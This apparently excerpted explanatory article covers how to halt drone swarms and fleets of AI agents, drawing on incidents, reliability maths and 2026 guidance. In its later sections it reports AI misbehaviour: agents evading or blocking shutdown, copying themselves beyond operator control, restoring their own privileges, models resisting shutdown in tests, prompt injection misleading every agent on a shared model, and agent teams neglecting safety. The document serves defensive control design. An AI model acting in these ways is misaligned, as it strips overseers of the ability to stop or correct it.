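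According to DroneXL (2026), Skymagic blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off and stressed that the interference wasn't deliberate. The change made the drones' positions less accurate, which triggered automatic failsafe landings. The crew brought the main fleet under control and landed it safely, according to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026).

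The failsafe seems to have worked as intended. Skymagic says that no drone left the safety boundary, in a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*. Nobody was injured, but Clarke (2026) writes in *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* that a harbour worker reported hearing drones smash onto a concrete marina 20 m away. People were safe largely because the drones were flying over water. Over a crowd, the same automatic landings could have brought dozens of drones down on people.

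It is still unclear what changed in the radio environment and why it affected 89 drones and not the other 900 or so. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to complete it in the fourth quarter of 2026. Until its report appears, the explanation is based mainly on the operator's account.

Random faults in separate drones can't plausibly explain the losses. If each drone in a fleet of 1,000 had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an emergency landing, the fleet would average one per show and have ten or more in about one show in nine million.

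### When safeguards fail together

The same reasoning applies to several safeguards on one drone. Suppose a drone has a stop command and a geofence, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a single fault can disable both, that figure is much too low.

Let p be the probability that one safeguard fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. The probability that both fail is about

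P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 900. Sharing a tenth of the failures makes a double failure almost 11 times as likely. The table also shows what happens with a third safeguard, if the shared cause disables all three:

| Share of failures in common | Two safeguards fail | Three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
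| 1% | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

At β = 0.1, adding a third safeguard achieves almost nothing. Reducing β to 0.01 with only two safeguards helps far more.

In a swarm, it also matters whether the shared cause is inside one drone or affects them all. If 100 drones need to stop and both safeguards have a 1 in 925 chance of failing together on each drone, the average number of missed stops is the same either way. If the cause is a loose battery connector, which fails separately in each drone, there is about a 10% chance that at least one drone keeps flying. If it is a software bug that affects every drone on the same day, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 100 keep flying, which is harder to handle because an operator who can chase one drone can't chase 100.

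Engineers can reduce β by making sure that safeguards don't depend on the same parts:

- **Radio:** The stop command can have its own radio, on a different frequency band from the drones' ordinary messages.
- **Sensors:** A geofence that uses satellite positioning needs a backup that doesn't, such as a pressure sensor that triggers a landing above a certain height.
- **Power:** The cut-off should have its own battery, as the Army's air units do.

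Separate parts still don't help if every safe state depends on the same condition. Holding, returning and landing gently all need enough thrust, and in Melbourne the wind left hundreds of drones without enough thrust at the same time. The remaining protection was the empty space below and around the fleet, which works without any equipment on the drone.

### Measuring the shared part

Designers usually have to guess β at first, because double failures are too rare to count. In fault-injection tests, engineers cause faults on purpose and record which safeguards stop working. For a drone, they could block satellite signals, jam one radio band, lower the battery voltage or freeze the main processor, preferably with the drone tethered or over a net. Each type of fault then adds

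(how often the fault occurs) × (share of tests in which both safeguards fail)

to the probability of a double failure. Suppose satellite positioning fails on one flight in 100, and both safeguards fail in 5 of 50 tests without it. This fault alone contributes 1 in 1,000. If the engineers then add a backup sensor and see no double failures in 300 tests, they can be 95% confident that the contribution is below about 1 in 10,000. To show the same thing with ordinary flights, they would need about 30,000 without a double failure.

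The calculation depends on knowing how often each fault occurs in real use, and the tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of. The tests also have to resemble the real flight. The night before the Melbourne accident, the crew tested ten drones for radio interference. The wind was too strong for the planned test, so they only hovered them at 10 m, and all ten landed normally. The next evening's show used 500 drones, with a planned maximum height of 126 m. The company now flies a single drone in the show area beforehand to measure the wind.

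## What carries over to fleets of software agents

Organisations increasingly hand work to fleets of AI agents. An agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, decides what to do next and then does it through other software. Stopping an agent does not make a machine fall from the air, but an operator who sends a stop command may find agents still working minutes later, often for the same reasons as with drones.

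A typical fleet has these parts:

- A coordinator splits a task into smaller ones and hands them out.
- Sub-agents carry out the smaller tasks, often at the same time.
- Tools are the programs that agents act through, such as a browser, a database or a payment system.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys or digital tokens that a tool requires before it accepts a request.
- Scheduled jobs start at set times, whether or not any agent is running.

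The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, adds that some agents can create sub-agents on their own, in ways operators don't always see.

A fleet of software agents is more centralized than a robot swarm. It usually has a coordinator, and every agent needs a computer, a network connection and a model, so the operator can intervene in several places. Shutting down the coordinator, the most obvious intervention, may achieve very little.

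### Why stopping the coordinator isn't enough

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with teams of one project-manager agent and eight coding agents. Each agent has its own queue of tasks and messages. A run ends when all the queues are empty or it reaches a time limit or, in some runs, a round limit. Once the manager has handed out the tasks, the coders can work without it. The researchers didn't test switching the manager off, but the design suggests that the coders would keep working.

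Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) states, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." By the time somebody stops an agent, it may have delegated tasks, given out keys to other services and started parallel processes. A scheduled job may also start a new coordinator later. Many servers restart any program that crashes, so the operator faces the same problem as with a swarm that replaces its "brain" robot.

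A stricter design avoids some of this. In *Kaer* (2026), agents cannot create other agents, all communication between them passes through the coordinator, and the coordinator runs subtasks one at a time. If the coordinator stops, at most one subtask should still be running. This design is slower because the agents can't work in parallel.

Even without an attack or emergency, fleets have the same missed stops and false stops as robot swarms. Problems with coordinating and running agents make up 22% of the issues in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Some workflows ran too long because of wrong termination signals or inconsistent stopping conditions. Others stopped too early, including one in which only the first agent in a chain ran.

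Sending the stop command to every agent is better, but it shouldn't be an ordinary message. In Srinivasan and colleagues' software, an agent doesn't check its queue again until the model has finished its turn, which can include many tool calls. A model may also mistake a forged instruction on a web page for a real one. The program around the model should therefore receive the stop command, check its signature and end the turn itself.

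The operator also needs to know which agents exist. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Denying access is the most useful of these in an emergency, because it blocks an unregistered sub-agent from using its tools even when the operator doesn't know the sub-agent exists and so can't send it a command.

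### A counterpart for each method

Most ways of stopping a robot have a counterpart in software, though each has a weak point:

| For robots | For software agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Signal to the program that runs each agent | Misses agents that nobody has on record |
| Lease | Short-lived credential | Works until it expires |
| Vote | Approval by several agents | One flaw can affect all the voters |
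| Peer audit | Agents that review each other's actions | Replays may differ, and reviewers may overlook problems |
| Geofence | Sandbox and network limits | Permitted tools can have effects outside |
| Energy limit | Cap on computing and spending | A cheap action can do great harm |
| Hardware cut-off | Revocation by the platform | Doesn't reach copies elsewhere |
| Interception | Blocking by outside services or network companies | Needs their cooperation |

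Software agents can be stopped more abruptly than drones. A drone needs room to brake, but an agent has no momentum, so it loses the use of a tool as soon as the tool rejects its next request. This doesn't stop requests that the tool has already accepted.

### How many calls an expiring credential allows

A short-lived credential works like a lease enforced by the tools. The agent has to keep obtaining new credentials from an issuing service, and to stop the fleet, the operator tells that service to issue no more. If n agents each make r calls a second and their credentials last another L seconds, the fleet can still make

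calls after the stop = n × r × L

After a stop, fifty agents that each make 2 calls a second can make up to 50 × 2 × 900 = 90,000 more calls if their credentials last 15 minutes, or 3,000 if they last 30 seconds. These worst cases assume that every agent renewed its credential just before the stop. If renewals are spread evenly, the averages are 45,000 and 1,500.

Shorter credentials add little traffic. Fifty agents that renew every 30 seconds make 100 renewal requests a minute, on top of 6,000 ordinary calls. But shorter credentials make the fleet more dependent on the issuing service. If agents renew halfway through a credential's life, a failure of that service stops the whole fleet within 30 seconds. With 15-minute credentials, engineers would have at least seven and a half minutes to repair it before the first agent stopped. As with robot swarms, the tradeoff is between missed stops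 and false stops, although a false stop usually does less damage in a software fleet than in a flying swarm.

Revoking a credential can be faster than letting it expire, but only if the revocation reaches the tools. Many tools check a credential's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked credential until it expires. The alternative, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, is to check every request with a central service. In the example, that service would have to handle 100 checks a second. If the tools saved the results for 5 seconds to reduce the load, the fleet could make up to 500 calls after a revocation.

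The agencies use a hypothetical case to show the danger of relying on saved approvals. An organization gives a customer-support software agent broad access at startup, and an attacker takes over an outside scheduling component. The agent keeps using its old approvals for sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time.

A lease can also limit an agent's running time. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant, creates a sub-agent for each step of a plan and allows each one to run for at most 60 seconds. A checking program looks for overdue sub-agents every half second and marks them as killed. At 2 calls a second, a sub-agent could make about 121 calls before being marked. The limit depends on the checking program, which is part of the same assistant, so it works well against a sub-agent that hangs but poorly against an attacker who controls the computer.

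Sub-agents, like robots, must get their leases from outside the fleet. If a parent can issue its child a new 15-minute credential one second before its own expires, and the child can do the same, the chain can continue indefinitely. A child's credential should expire no later than its parent's.

### How server clusters isolate a silent machine

Engineers who run databases have dealt with unresponsive machines for decades. In a server cluster, several computers share a job, and if one stops responding, another takes over. But the first machine may have only frozen for a moment. When it resumes, both machines may write to the same data and corrupt it.

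A fencing token prevents this by making the storage system refuse the old machine:

1. Machine A receives a lease to write to the database, along with the number 7.
2. A freezes, and its lease expires.
3. Machine B receives the next lease, with the number 8. The storage system notes the 8 when B first writes.
4. A wakes up and tries to finish its own write with the number 7. The storage system has already seen a higher number, so it refuses.

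Nobody has to find out whether A was dead, slow or cut off. A compromised machine could make up a higher number, so the lease service should sign the numbers it issues.

The same method can stop a fleet of agents. The operator puts a generation number in every credential and, in an emergency, tells each tool to refuse credentials from the current generation. This message has to reach the tools instead of the agents, and there are fewer tools. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of being unreachable, a message reaches all of 50 agents 61% of the time, but all of five tools 95% of the time. A bank or an outside email service probably won't check the operator's generation numbers, so calls to such services should pass through a gateway that does.

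Some clusters also switch off the unresponsive machine's power. Engineers call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". The cluster sends a command to a remotely controlled power strip or to a small management processor in the machine, and lets another machine take over only after it receives confirmation. If no confirmation comes, it is safer to wait, since the old machine may still be running.

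Remote power-off resembles the Army's kill switch, but it uses a wired network instead of radio, and it has similar weaknesses. If the management processor shares the machine's power supply, a power failure shuts down both, and the cluster can't confirm that the machine is off. A cluster that splits in two also needs a quorum rule, or each half may switch off the other.

Cutting a machine's power stops every software agent running on it, including the healthy ones, but doesn't stop agents on other machines. It is most useful when someone has compromised the machine's operating system and the operator can no longer trust any software on it.

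### Limits on reach and spending

A sandbox confines a program to certain files, commands and network addresses. Like a geofence, it works without the cooperation of the agent inside it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating high-risk agents from the rest and preventing agents from altering the logs of their own actions.

Sandboxes share two other weaknesses with geofences. A boundary in the wrong place protects nobody, as the Orlando drone show demonstrated, and an agent can do harm without leaving the permitted area. If the sandbox lets an agent send email, the agent can send a damaging one to anybody in the world. A software agent's tools may also act outside the area the operator monitors, a problem that airspace doesn't have. The limits should therefore cover both which tools an agent can reach and what it may ask each tool to do, such as reading a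 customer's account but not changing it.

Caps on computing and spending limit how long software agents can run, as batteries do for robots. A fleet with budget B left can make B/c more calls if each call costs c. With $200 left and calls at 2 cents each, the 50 agents can make 10,000 more calls, which takes them 100 seconds.

This works only if the count is up to date. If the billing system adds up the spending every ten minutes, the fleet could make 60,000 calls between two counts and spend $1,200. The gateway should therefore deduct the cost of each call from the remaining budget before passing the call on.

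Unlike credentials, prepaid budgets limit total spending no matter how many sub-agents a parent creates. If a parent has $4 left and must pay for its sub-agents out of that, they can spend only $4 between them. A rate limit on the whole fleet works the same way. A limit of 20 calls a second reduces the 90,000 calls to 18,000, and adding agents only slows each agent down.

A battery at least limits how far a drone can travel, but an agent's budget does little to limit the harm it can do. A single 2-cent call can delete a database or approve a large payment. Spending caps are a good defence against loops and runaway copying, but dangerous actions need their own limits, such as a maximum payment or a person's approval.

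Many fleets already cap the number of steps. The systems surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) stop either at such a cap or on an outside signal, such as confirmation that an answer is correct. The survey found none that trains the coordinator to decide when to stop. This gap in the research matters for saving money, but in an emergency a limit that doesn't depend on the coordinator's judgement is preferable.

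### Revocation by the platform

The nearest equivalent to RoboRebound's chip is the platform, meaning the systems that host the agents and manage their accounts. It can end processes, cancel credentials and cut off access to the model. An operator who wants to halt a fleet should use these powers in a sensible order:

1. Block the creation of new agents, and suspend scheduled jobs and automatic restarts.
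2. Cancel the fleet's credentials, and have the gateway refuse its calls.
3. End the running processes, but keep their logs.
4. Compare the registry with what is still running, and look for attempts to use the cancelled credentials.

Starting with the third step would be a mistake, because the servers might restart the agents as fast as the operator ended them, and any sub-agent the operator didn't know about would still have working credentials.

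The cut-off is reliable only to the extent that the agents cannot reverse it. An agent with administrator rights on the platform could restore its own access, much as a compromised drone could restart its chip if a wire ran to the reset pin. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They also give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Such an agent could also block a stop command to prevent an interruption, even without an attacker.

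### Copies and reaction times

Unlike a quadcopter in flight, a software agent with access to computing power may be able to start more agents, which may be able to start others. Suppose the 50 agents double in number every five minutes and the new ones use their parents' credentials. After 15 minutes there are 400 agents, and together they have made about 303,000 calls, compared with 90,000 without copying. With 30-second credentials, copying raises the total only from 3,000 to about 3,100.

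Copying also makes it harder to stop a fleet completely. An agent that uses a model with publicly available weights can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. If a copy and its credentials reach a machine outside the operator's control, the copy keeps running after the operator stops the original. The operator can still cancel the credentials the copy took, but not any accounts it opened for itself. Whoever runs the copy's new machine or the services it uses would have to block it, so the operator needs outside help, as with a drone that nobody can command.

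The other difference is speed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. If somebody takes two minutes to notice an alarm, work out what is wrong and order a stop, the fleet will already have made 12,000 calls. If the credentials take another 30 seconds to expire, the total reaches 15,000. As with a runaway drone, slow detection accounts for most of the total.

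So the first response has to be automatic. A gateway could pause any agent that suddenly makes ten times its usual number of calls or tries to use a tool it has never needed. A pause, like a drone hovering for a few seconds before it lands, is easy to reverse, so the trigger can be fairly sensitive.

### Half-finished transactions

Stopping an agent partway through a task may leave the work in a worse state than never starting it or letting it finish. Suppose an agent handles refunds by paying the customer and then recording the payment. If it stops between the two steps, the refund is still recorded as unpaid, and the next agent may pay it again.

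If each of the 50 agents starts a refund every 20 seconds and takes 4 seconds to complete it, an average of ten refunds are in progress at any moment. A sudden stop would leave about that many half finished.

Within a single database, engineers solved this long ago with transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. That doesn't work when the steps involve a bank, an email service and a stock system that know nothing of each other. There are partial remedies:

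- The agent records what it intends to do before it does it, so that somebody can later find the unfinished work.
- Each payment carries a unique number, and the bank refuses a second payment with the same number.
- Each step has a matching step that reverses it, such as cancelling an order.

Some steps have no reverse. Nobody can unsend an email, and a payment to a fraudster may be gone for good.

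Switching an agent off is therefore not always safe. The operator could give it ten seconds to finish or undo what it has started, with a credential that permits nothing else. A compromised agent could misuse even this limited access, so it seems better to stop the agent at once and leave the clean-up to a separate, much simpler program, like the small trusted landing controller on a drone.

### One flaw in every agent

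Voting and peer audits assume that at most f members are compromised. That assumption is plausible if an attacker has to break into robots one at a time. But the agents in a fleet often all run on the same model, so a sentence in a document that misleads one of them may mislead every agent that reads it. A faulty model update also reaches all of them. In a fleet of 50 agents, all 50 could then be compromised at once, and no quorum rule works in that case.

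In comments to the US standards agency, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lists correlated failure among agents that share a model as a distinct threat. It also argues that monitoring agents one by one can't reveal harmful behaviour that arises from their interaction. Neither claim rests on measurements, but the first follows almost directly from how people build fleets.

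Running the agents on several models helps if the models' flaws are unrelated. A vote that can either stop the fleet or keep it running requires more than three times as many members as there are compromised ones, so a fleet of 50 can tolerate 16. If three models are shared out evenly, a flaw in one could affect 17 agents, one more than the limit. With four models, that number falls to 13. A vote that can only stop the fleet tolerates up to 24 compromised agents if all the others can vote, so three models are enough. However, models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and share some weaknesses, and a designer cannot easily tell how many.

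A shared flaw won't necessarily affect every agent at the same time. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a misleading document may fool some agents and not others. This variation offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

The same variability complicates replay audits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical, because of random choices in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the environment. Fixing the random choices removes one cause, but tiny rounding differences between computers can still change an answer.

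An auditor could instead treat the model's answers as recorded inputs and replay only the program around the model. This would show whether the program correctly carried out the model's answers, provided the model's host signed each answer so nobody could alter it later. It would not show whether the answers were good. To judge that, a reviewer has to check each action against a rule, such as "no refund larger than the purchase", and rules leave gaps that an attacker can use.

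The agencies also recommend checking that an agent is running unmodified code. This has a similar limit, because a misleading document can change what the agent does without changing its code.

### Whether agents check each other's work

A reviewer also has to check the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether teams of agents maintain safety as well as a single agent on the same model. They used five Claude models from Anthropic, and all the agents were cooperative.

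In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, of whom 28 had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average is $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

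Teams chose safety less often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence about how a fleet will behave.

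The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did. Agents kept to their own part of the job. Across all models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and fixing.

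In that analysis, another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour, and it had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced the labels. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The results on remedies are more relevant to halting a fleet. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Even this left a gap of 8 points for one model in the news task.

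The experiments didn't involve stopping anything, so they don't show whether agents would report or halt another agent that misbehaves, but they make it risky to assume so. A designer who wants agents to monitor each other should explicitly assign that job to one of them and keep the power to revoke credentials in a separate program, because the monitoring agent can have the same flaw it is meant to catch.

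### Guidance published in 2026

In February 2026, Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile grades agents from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where people only observe. For the top two levels, the profile requires emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions that depend on each agent's role.

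They recommend automatic shutdown when an agent exceeds its authorized scope or crosses a risk threshold, partial shutdowns that remove only some of its abilities, and a manual method as a last resort. Organizations should also guard against agents that try to evade shutdown, find the cause of a problem before switching an agent back on, and test agents during partial system failures. Designers of robot swarms would find these measures familiar.

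A month later, the review from Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology objected that the profile treats shutdown as if there were only one agent to stop. It also criticized checkpoints that bring in a person after a set number of calls or amount of time, because the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. The second criticism is convincing for a fast fleet. At 100 calls a second, a checkpoint after 1,000 calls comes ten seconds into the job. Requiring approval before each dangerous action is slower, but it brings in a person before the agent acts.

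The first criticism seems a little harsh. According to PPC Land, the profile also covers secure delegation and dividing tasks to limit the damage from one compromised agent. The review recommends its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, including a kill switch, a way to undo changes and isolate an agent, and limits on spending and speed. The list is sensible, but the review includes no test results showing that the controls work together on a real fleet.

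Microsoft has approached the problem through the model itself, publishing a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

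Rules like these are worth having because some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, as Fortune (2026) reports. But a model that accepts shutdown, like a drone programmed to obey a stop command, helps only if the command arrives and no attacker has misled it.

The most cautious advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, use them only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and prioritize containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency. In effect, they advise against deploying a fleet for now if its actions can't be undone.
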